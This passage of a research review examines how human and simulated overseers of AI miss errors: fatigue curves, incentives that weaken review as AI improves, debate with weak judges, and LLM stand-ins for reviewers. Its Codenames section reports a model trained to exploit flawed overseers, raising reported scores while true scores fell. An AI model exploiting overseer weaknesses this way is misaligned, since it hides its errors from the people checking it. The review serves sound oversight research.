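FALCON's only human data on fatigue is a curve in which radiologists' rate of correctly recalling women for further tests falls from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, with no warm-up. The researchers applied this curve to the simulated expert on the colon slides, and FALCON still beat the other methods. This was another simulation, and no radiologist worked with the system, although the researchers call it a real-world human study.

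The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), in which Cowley and Gale found that performance declined after 70 or 80 minutes. In *The time course of cancer detection performance* (2011), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues interpreted the result as a threshold for recall that rises with time, so the decline may not be a loss of ability. A reader whose threshold rises would also recall fewer healthy women, whereas FALCON's tired expert gets worse at everything.

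Evidence from ordinary clinical work is harder to reconcile with any of these curves. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in English screening. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over as many as 200 women read without a 20-minute break. Their recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

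Easier cases toward the end of each session probably don't explain this pattern, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and recalls fell with time for both. The paper also discusses a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that did find a decline in detection. In relative terms, radiologists there detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms over their first 100 cases, while the curve used to test FALCON falls by 15% over the same number of readings.

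If Turan's formula described the English readers, their capacity would be at least 200, and sending them more cases within that limit would do no harm. This doesn't show that people who approve an agent's commands do not tire, because the screening experts were specialists who set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Someone whom an agent keeps interrupting in the middle of a project can do neither. Still, modellers cannot assume a steep decline just because a task is long and repetitive, so they should include a flat curve among those they try.

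### Experts whose accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns from the expert's record how reliable the expert is likely to be at each point, without assuming a fixed form for the curve. The system should hand over a case whenever the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as that of the AI's best answer.

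Under this rule, tracking an expert's decline is useful only if the expert's accuracy falls below the AI's. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being right about a certain kind of image. If the expert's accuracy falls from 97% to 85% during the day, the system should give these images to the expert in the morning and let the AI decide them in the afternoon. If the expert's accuracy falls only to 92%, the system should give them to the expert all day, whether or not it tracks the decline.

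For one experiment, Mou and colleagues took their curves from real people, using an existing dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second half of the session for 18 workers (0.7%). The researchers picked three of these with distinct patterns, none of which looks much like a straight-line decline to a minimum. The first worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then accuracy collapsed. The second worker's accuracy dropped briefly to about 15% and recovered. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

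A system that did not account for time scored 90.4% to 93.9% with simulated versions of these workers, and letting it adapt added 0.9 to 3.5 points. The researchers then replayed the workers' actual answers. The recurrent version of their system, which receives feedback on the expert's past answers, gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest gain. The replay is a useful check because the simulated workers, unlike real ones, find every image equally hard. But the researchers had drawn the curves from these same answers, so the replay doesn't show whether a worker would drift in the same way on another day.

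Most of the gain came from having the pattern in advance. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it hands to the expert. If it has stopped relying on a tired expert, it may therefore not detect that the expert has recovered.

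A second experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the day. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each draft with the version a senior colleague approved. The drafts needed more changes as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the accuracy of actual radiologists and found the drift too small to change which cases the system should hand over. They then multiplied the swings within each day by six for one group and by three for the other. With this larger drift, the system's score rose from 0.792 to 0.837 in the first group and from 0.774 to 0.807 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

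They describe the exaggerated version openly as a stress test. The result before they exaggerated it is the more informative one for oversight. Here was a documented pattern of fatigue in professionals, set to a plausible scale, and a system that ignored it would have made the same decisions. (A third experiment, on hateful posts, used invented curves and gained 0.4 to 1.4 points.)

### A reviewer who decides not to look

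The simulated experts described so far always try their best, but their performance declines. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School instead model a reviewer who never tires but has little reason to look for errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewing takes effort, and when the AI rarely errs, almost all of that effort goes into confirming correct work. The rarer the errors, the more a firm has to pay to keep people looking for them.

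Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the argument in a general form. The AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort. If the worker earns R for every correct final output, the expected payoff per task is

$$R\,\bigl[1 - p\,(1 - q(e))\bigr] - c(e)$$

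Extra effort raises the payoff only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. The worker therefore stops where the marginal gain, R p q′(e), equals the marginal cost, c′(e). In the simplest version, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the reward needed to obtain a catch rate of e is

$$R = \frac{e}{p}$$

To get a catch rate of 80%, the employer has to pay 8 per correct output when the AI errs on one task in ten, 80 when it errs on one in a hundred, and 800 when it errs on one in a thousand. The worker's cost of effort is 0.32 in all three cases.

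Most employers will not raise pay tenfold because their software has improved. If the reward stays at 8 and the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the worker's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%. Escaped errors then rise from 2% of all tasks to 3%, so the better AI makes the whole system worse. Further improvement eventually reverses this. At an error rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of tasks end in an escaped error, but the reviewer contributes little to that result, catching only 8% of the errors.

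The model quantifies Moray's point that occasional checking may be sensible. It also gives a reason for caution when reusing catch rates, since a rate measured with an error-prone AI may not hold for a better one, even with the same reviewers in the same state. Reviewers' beliefs about the AI matter too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's ability and set their effort accordingly.

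Yin and colleagues also prove that the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer under any scheme that bases pay only on whether the final outputs are correct. This includes bonuses for high overall accuracy and random spot checks. If workers care only about average pay, the proven minimum for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. It triples as the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, while the simple reward grows a hundredfold.

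The paradox depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that pay never drops below zero. In the simple example with one error in a hundred, an employer could instead fine the worker 80 for each escaped error. The worker would lose an average of only 0.16 per task, which a modest wage would cover. Few people would accept such a contract, but the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit works a little like that fine. The second assumption is that the employer pays for correct outputs whether the AI or the worker got them right. A bounty of 80 for each AI error the worker corrects would produce the same catch rate at an average cost of 0.64 per task, though the employer would have to verify the corrections, and workers who dislike uncertain income would want more pay. So the paradox is strongest where reviewers earn a flat rate for correct work and face no serious consequences for a miss, an arrangement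 that is common but not universal.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying workers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted fault and the bonus is 16, the worker in the simple example again chooses a catch rate of 80%, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. For this to work, the worker must know that planted faults exist and be unable to identify them without doing the check.

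Wharton also recommends AI with predictable weak spots, which under the formula could greatly reduce what the employer pays. If the AI errs on 1% of tasks, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks and the reviewer can recognise that tenth, the error rate within it is 10%. The employer can then pay 8 on each of those tasks instead of 80 on every task, which cuts the total to a hundredth. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the simple version, halving the cost of effort halves the necessary reward.

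### Data and assumptions compared

| Model | Why the catch rate falls | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan | Number of reviews so far | Risk scores for 125 hand-labelled actions | The whole curve, including a perfect start |
| FALCON | Number of images handed over so far | Images, the AI's errors and one mammogram curve used as a check | The range of curves, random errors and no rest within a session |
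| Mou and colleagues | Position in the session or week | Three selected workers' accuracy and the timing of radiologists' drift | The size of the radiologists' drift, the hate-speech curves and a pattern that mostly repeats |
| Bastani and Cachon, in the form given by Yin and colleagues | Too little reward for looking | Nothing about reviewers | Workers who know the AI's error rate and weigh pay against effort |

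None of these models was fitted to data from people approving an agent's actions. The first three also represent the reviewer by a single accuracy figure that changes with time or load, so they cannot separate lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion. The mammogram studies suggest that this omission is serious, because false alarms in those studies changed much more than catches did.

The models also imply different remedies. Rest restores the reviewers in the first two models but not the reviewer in Bastani and Cachon's, who looks harder only if errors become more common or catching them is better rewarded. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of reviewer apart by giving some people a break and others a bonus. A filter that removes mostly sound items helps with both kinds. If it halves the load and keeps 80% of the errors, a tiring reviewer stays fresher, and errors become 1.6 times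 as common among the remaining items, which gives a calculating reviewer more reason to look.

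## Overseers simulated by programs and language models

In the fatigue formulas, chance determines which faults a reviewer misses. People miss particular faults for particular reasons, and a simulated overseer has to examine the work to do the same. The simplest overseers that examine the work are the short programs in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, an experiment based on the party game Codenames.

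### Programs with one chosen flaw

In the experiment's version of the game, the first player sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. The second player is a fixed program that guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. If the three words most similar to the clue are good and the fourth is bad, the score is 3.

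The researchers trained a language model to give the clues and rewarded it according to an overseer's score. Under the base protocol, the overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer. This count is the true score if the overseer makes no mistakes. The lazy overseer skips good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low. The negligent overseer skips bad words and the biased overseer halves the similarity of two bad words, so both sometimes score a clue too high.

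Two other protocols help the overseer. In consultancy, the model lists the words its clue targets, and the overseer judges only whether the guesser will pick them all. The lazy overseer therefore doesn't search the good words. In critiques, a second model also objects to the clue, claiming that the guesser will pick a certain bad word before one of the targets. The overseer decides whether any objection is right, so it doesn't search the bad words either.

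In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for exploiting the overseer's errors. The model received extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would, and its reward was unchanged when the two agreed. This training can expose a weakness that the model happens not to exploit in ordinary training.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score (without / with incentive) | Overseer's score (without / with incentive) |
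|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Flawless | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.29 / 3.29 |
| Base | Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 2.40 / 2.30 |
| Base | Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 4.22 / 4.00 |
| Base | Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 4.26 / 3.94 |
| Consultancy | Flawless or lazy | 3.11 / 3.11 | 1.46 / 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.10 / 2.04 |
| Critiques | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 / 2.87 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 / 2.40 | 1.90 / 2.12 |

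Under the base protocol, adding the incentive lowered the negligent overseer's average reported score only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell by more than a third, to 1.73. Someone who saw only the overseer's scores would have noticed little of this drop. The lazy overseer's mistakes were safer, because it undervalued good clues and did not pass bad ones.

Under critiques, the negligent overseer reported a score of 0.80 when the true score was 2.87. These numbers are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show a severe underestimate. The overseer's score is the number of target words if it accepts the clue and zero if it doesn't. The trained model learned to name either all six words or none as targets, and a clue with no targets gets zero from the overseer even if the guesser finds three good words. The fair comparison is between the true scores, which were 2.87 under critiques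 and 1.73 under the base protocol.

Critiques make up for negligence because the critic finds the dangerous word and the overseer only has to compare it with a target. They do not make up for bias because a biased overseer still gets that comparison wrong. The researchers also replaced the language model with a procedure that sampled possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With this procedure, a biased overseer and the incentive, the true score was 1.16 under both the base protocol and critiques, while the overseer reported about 3.9.

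Part of the good result for negligence follows from the code. Under critiques the program never searches the bad words, so the negligent overseer has nothing to skip and runs exactly like the flawless one. The researchers acknowledge this, and confirmed it by starting the duplicate runs and stopping them once the first training steps came out identical. The experiment did measure how far training exploits a flaw that the protocol doesn't cover, and how well a model learns to play when its overseer needs a critic. With a flawless overseer, the model reached 2.95 under critiques and 3.29 under the base protocol, although the base run was half as long.

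A reader's comment on the experiment gives another reason why critiques look so strong. The critic's most damaging objection names the bad word that limits the true score, so no objection can be more convincing than it deserves to be. In real code review, a critic might persuade the reviewer to reject sound code. The model was also small and is now old (Llama-2 7B, from 2023), so the numbers are not a reliable guide to current systems.

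A more basic doubt is whether the program behaves like a negligent human overseer. It skips bad words but reads every critique, whereas a person who skims the work may well skim the critiques too.

### Weak models as judges

Some language models behave like that person. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, again called consultancy, the judge heard only the side that defended the answer. The problems were 976 programming contest tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which a program can check the judge's verdict.

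The researchers scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the catch rate (the share of wrong answers the judges rejected) rose by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate stayed roughly flat. This means the judges had become better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than just rejecting more answers overall.

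The critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of such verdicts when it heard one side, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. It summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so it is unclear from these five pairings which condition matters more. Later rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement.

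A weak judge is a reasonable stand-in for a reviewer who knows less than the AI. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5%. The gpt-oss judge checked less when another opinion was available, which resembles over-trust. People also accept conclusions too early for other reasons, such as confirmation bias, and only experiments on people can measure these.

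The judge also lacks other human weaknesses. It starts afresh on each problem, so its attention doesn't decline over hundreds of verdicts. It has no other work to do and no colleagues it might annoy by objecting. The experiment also could not have produced the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss faults because they are rare, since the stronger models working alone failed on 26% to 40% of the problems. If a protocol helps a weak judge in this experiment, that shows it can compensate for limited ability, but not how it would perform with a tired or hurried reviewer.

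### Simulated users compared with people

Researchers could represent those weaknesses by telling a language model to behave like a human reviewer. Few studies have compared such simulated reviewers with real ones, but several have compared simulated and real users of AI systems, who make similar decisions about whether to accept what an AI has done.

The largest study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compares 31 simulators with 451 people. The people played customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and dealt with the same AI agent as the simulators. The researchers combined six measures of how closely simulators match people into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how users talk, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two cover how users rate the service and how often the agent succeeds with them.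 Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

Simulated users were slow to push back after an error and rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. A simulated reviewer that behaved this way would object too rarely, which would make the escape rate look worse than it is.

Simulators can also make people too careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compared twelve models with published experiments, and their average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. When the researchers wrote each character's background to suit the questionnaire, 754 of 759 simulated people chose the highest answer on a five-point scale for how often they shred or burn personal documents before disposing of them. A simulated reviewer that careful would make oversight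 look better than it is. Since the error may go either way, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nearly 9 points. If two oversight protocols differed by 5 points in such a test, changing the simulator could easily affect the score more than changing the protocol.

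The same study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 points across six levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance probably explains some of this gap, but it can hardly explain all of it. The researchers set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task, and an agent that fails a task all five times has probably been a little unlucky.

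The simulation was also worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, with average differences of 20.3 and 11.7 points respectively. The agent's success rate differed only slightly between the four countries, and those differences were not statistically significant.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) studied a decision closer to a reviewer's. In an earlier experiment, 50 people had read the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen either to rely on it or to look up the answer themselves. They relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded confident and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. Even the closest model's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. One small model looked up every answer,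 and another relied on nearly everything, including 66% to 93% of the unsure answers.

An evaluator might accept errors in the overall level of reliance if the simulator correctly showed which conditions make people rely more, but this one didn't. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6 points, and estimates from a second group of 50 people by an expected 3.5. The result doesn't rule out better simulators, because this one used open models with at most 72 billion parameters and the original experiment had published only averages. It does show that simulators are worth comparing with a trivial rule, such as assuming no differences.

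### Tests that miss a bad simulator

To improve a simulator, a team needs tests that can identify a better one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, examined such tests using real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games together. For each session, they ran a normal simulated user and a version with one of ten deliberate defects, then checked whether the tests gave the defective version a lower score. One defect made the simulated user favour a particular agent and excuse its errors, and another made it approve broken work.

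Four existing suites of tests detected six, five, six and none of the ten defects. The suite that detected none also produced the 76.0 and 92.7 above, although Zhou and colleagues had moved it from customer service to a different kind of work. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranking. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. A test of oversight has to accurately represent reviewers who approve broken work, so a high score for general resemblance to people is poor evidence that a simulator can imitate such a reviewer.

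Zhou and colleagues then built a suite that detected all ten defects, though this is less impressive because they had chosen the defects themselves. In a more demanding test, they set a pass mark that let through only 5% of the groups of simulated users who approved broken work, then checked how many groups of normal simulated users passed. All of the normal groups passed on one of their measures, compared with 26% on the best existing measure. They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users, so an evaluator may have to choose between accurate rankings and realistic behavior.

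### Telling a model to be biased, ignorant or hurried

Perhaps the simulators did badly because their instructions didn't describe in enough detail how people go wrong. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tried three levels of instruction. First, 1,648 people made choices in a chat after either an easy or a mentally demanding conversation. The choices tested for the framing effect, in which people choose differently when only the wording of the options changes, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever option one already has. Language models then predicted each person's choice from their background and conversation.

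When simply told to act as a participant, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in nine of twelve cases matched the human results on whether a bias was present, but it greatly exaggerated the effects. In one status quo problem, about whether to leave one's present college for another, the effect was 0.46 in people after an easy conversation and 2.78 in the model, on a scale that ends at 3.14. When the researchers told the model to be highly susceptible to bias, it showed bias in eleven of the twelve cases, although people had shown it in only six. In an investment problem where people showed practically no bias, the model's bias was close to the maximum.

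The demanding conversation is this experiment's closest approximation of a tired reviewer. It more than doubled one framing effect in people, from 0.23 to 0.57. With the plain instruction, the model's effect fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0. When told to be biased, the model produced effects of 0.35 and 0.74, close to the human pattern, but the same instruction had produced a spurious bias in the investment problem. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, matching the human results in four of twelve cases under the plain instruction. The detailed results support the abstract's claim that the models reproduced the effect of mental load, but only for some models and instructions.

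Ignorance is also hard to simulate. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven who may not always answer correctly. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% to 99% correctly. Within each model family, the more capable model usually matched the pupils less closely. Random guessing got 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

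Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap with a restriction that the model could not ignore. They first had the model extract a limited number of statements from the text, then made it answer from those statements alone. The limit represents a child's working memory. The Codenames overseers use the same principle, since the program never looks at the words it is meant to miss.

Studies of time pressure support the same conclusion. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), models given urgent instructions wrote shorter answers, but their accuracy on the easier tests hardly changed. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared how people and models decide whether someone has broken a rule. Under time pressure, people gave less weight to the rule's wording and more to its purpose. GPT-4o and a Llama model did not change, and Claude moved in the opposite direction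 from people in one class of case. The models were told to hurry but still had the time they needed.

By contrast, *StressPrompt* (2024) reports that moderately stressful prompts improved models' performance and very stressful ones impaired it, much as moderate and severe stress are supposed to do in people. This similarity is weak evidence of a similar process, because a stressful prompt may just distract a model with irrelevant text. Instructions can also help in some cases. In the security and privacy comparison, asking models to weigh effort against benefit as people do raised the average score by 2.6 points, and scores on some individual tests were above 95.

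### Does a simulator have to think like a person?

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures should be expected. A language model learns from text, so it should respond in a human way to inputs worded like those it has seen. But it may not do so for inputs that are similar only in meaning, or for a new experiment, and new situations are the reason to run a simulation.

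Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. GPT-3.5's ratings of such scenarios had correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.95). The researchers changed a few words in each scenario to give it a very different meaning. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.9 (clearly wrong) to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8. In another, both people and the model thought it wrong to close a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in. When a mosquito replaced the neighbour, people approved, but the model still rated the act −3.3.

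GPT-4o-mini is a small and dated model, and a current one would probably notice the mosquito. A stronger model understands more of what it reads, which removes the errors in these scenarios. But the reading test shows that this understanding also makes it harder for the model to miss what a tired overseer would miss.

The best counterexample is Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of psychological experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every model built for a single task. Centaur can also reproduce human mistakes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examined a learning task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was last rewarded, and found that Centaur produced nearly the same mixture of good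 and poor strategies as people did. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) finds that models without the usual training as assistants also make many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do.

Both works on Centaur nevertheless deny that it models human thought. Pirolli calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and the other finds that it departs from the limits proposed in theories of human learning. This objection matters less for estimating the escape rate than it does in psychology, because an evaluator only needs a simulator that misses the same faults as human reviewers at the same rate, even if it does so by imitation.

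Simulators become harder to trust when the evaluator changes something. Suppose a simulator has learned from 10,000 human approvals of file deletions, and a team then uses it to test a screen that groups twenty commands under one button. Its prediction may be sound if it models the real causes of human error, such as limited time and memory. If it has learned only which deletions people approved, nobody knows how it will respond to the new screen. Schröder and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare a model with people again for every new use. Repeating the comparison removes much of the saving, but simulators are still useful for trying out many small variations on a situation where the model has already matched people.

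### Turan's three reviewers

Of the studies here, Turan's comes closest to simulating the reviewer of an AI agent. It uses three language-model personas, whose agreement on the 125 agent actions was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with the cautious one (0.42) and the strict one (0.47).

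Turan concludes that there is no single correct answer to whether an action is risky, which may be true, but these numbers are weak support for it. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, mostly because Turan's instructions told them to accept different levels of risk. Three people hired from the same security team might agree much more, or disagree about different actions. The personas' majority verdict matched Turan's own labels for 74% of the actions, but this compares them with only one person.

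Turan calls the personas a proxy and proposes a study with human reviewers. The personas also never get tired. The fatigue simulation uses a formula instead of the personas to decide approvals, so nobody has yet simulated a reviewer that both reads the action and gets worse over the day.

### Validating a simulated tired reviewer

Suppose a team builds that combination, a simulated reviewer who has been approving an agent's commands for three hours. The team would need to compare the simulated reviewer with people on at least four points before using it to estimate an escape rate.

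The first is the catch rate, together with the false-alarm rate, since a simulator that rejected half of all commands at random could match the catch rate of a careful reviewer. The difference between two groups of people can serve as the standard for how close a simulator needs to be. In the reading test, two halves of the pupils averaged 69% and 66%, so a simulator within about three points of the first half would have matched it as well as the second half did.

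The simulator's performance should decline over a shift at the same rate and in the same way as people's, because a drop in catches alone calls for a different remedy from a drop in both catches and false alarms. Telling the model to act tired is unlikely to achieve this. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), models also fail to form realistic habits, and some detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A safer design would follow Balog and Bakken and restrict what the model can read. The program could show the model each command in full, with its context, at the start of a shift and show it less as the hours pass, at a rate based on measurements of people.

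Those measurements require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, researchers need about 290 faults in each half of the shift, even if they treat every decision as independent. If one command in a hundred is faulty, that means about 29,000 commands per half. Researchers can divide these among many reviewers. They can also plant extra faults, but reviewers who see faults often will object more readily than they would at work.

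Third, the simulator has to miss the same kinds of fault as people. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are subtle, and an automated filter catches every obvious one and no subtle one. Add a reviewer who catches half of all faults. If the reviewer's misses are random, half of the subtle faults get past both checks and the escape rate is 25%. If the reviewer catches only the obvious faults, as the filter does, the escape rate is 50%. The simulated expert in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* makes random errors, so it would give the 25% figure.

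A model that finds the same items hard as people do may still not be a realistic substitute for a human reviewer. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) gave people and language models that can process images the same visual search tasks. Across 18 conditions, the error rates of people and models correlated at 0.82, so the same kinds of display were hard for both. But people found targets more easily in the centre of the screen and did worse on the left, while position made little difference to the models. A team that used such a model to decide where to put a warning on an approval screen would not learn which positions people overlook.

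Lastly, a simulated reviewer should respond to feedback as people do. Airport screeners detected rare threats better after a burst of frequent ones, and hearing about a missed fault should change a simulated reviewer in the same direction and by a similar amount. Evidence from a different kind of persuasion is discouraging. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether six models could simulate 391 people reconsidering their opinions after reading Reddit comments. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Five of the six had no consistent lean in either direction when they started from a person's real opinion, but all six failed when they had to invent the starting opinion.

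A team could therefore start the simulator from a real reviewer's measured catch rate, tell the simulator and the reviewer about the same missed fault, and compare their next few hundred decisions. The comparison should include some reviewers whose earlier records were not used to build the simulator. The team could also follow Zhou and colleagues and build a second version that approves everything after the third hour. If that version does not score clearly worse in the comparison with people, a good score for the first version is not evidence that it is realistic.

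## Experiments on people checking AI work

In several recent experiments, people checked AI work that the researchers already knew contained specific faulty items. The results provide some of the measurements a simulated reviewer has to match. But in most of these experiments at least a quarter of the items were faulty, far more than in ordinary work, so people probably caught a larger share of the faulty items than they would in ordinary work.

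### Accepting a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues asked whether people can correct an AI that they know is usually but not always right. They gave 192 online participants hard questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-4, and then estimated again. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

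In some earlier experiments, the AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always agreed with it would score 50%. In this experiment, always agreeing with GPT-4 would score 75%, so a checking procedure has to beat 75% to improve on simply trusting the AI.

Neither procedure was better overall, although reading both arguments helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In a second experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online, one group with guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

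Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, possibly because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

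Copying the AI's answer when unsure can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 70%. An AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person copies the AI instead of guessing, the expected score rises to 85%, better than either alone, even though the person catches none of the AI's errors on the questions they couldn't answer. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy scores 98.8%, only 0.8 percentage points more than the AI alone.

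*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The 3,957 questions covered tasks such as checking facts and recognising unsafe plans by an AI agent. At least three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. One form of help showed raters three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, with short reasons. In the other form, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

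| Group accuracy | No help | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because two large effects nearly cancelled out. With Sonnet's candidates, groups did 16.1 points worse on the 35% of questions Sonnet had got wrong and 7.3 points better on the other 65%. The same pattern appeared when groups judged the plans, a task closer to oversight. They recognised fewer of the unsafe plans and more of the safe ones, so they had become more willing to approve plans.

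Shi and colleagues call the comparison between conditions observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. But weaker raters in the assisted groups probably don't explain the difference, because weaker raters should have done worse on every kind of question, and these groups did better where the AI was right.

A very simple model fits these results fairly well. Suppose a group copies the AI's answer on a share f of questions and otherwise answers as it would have without help. Where the AI is wrong, its accuracy is

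$$\text{aided accuracy} = (1 - f) \times \text{unaided accuracy}$$

From the table, f is 44% for Sonnet and 40% for Gemini. Copying at these rates should raise accuracy by about 10 and 9 points on the questions the AI got right. The actual rises were 7.3 and 11.5 points, which is close for a model with one adjustable number. The rates are rough, partly because they describe groups rather than individual raters, and because the answers that defined "wrong" came from separate runs of the models, so raters may have seen different answers.

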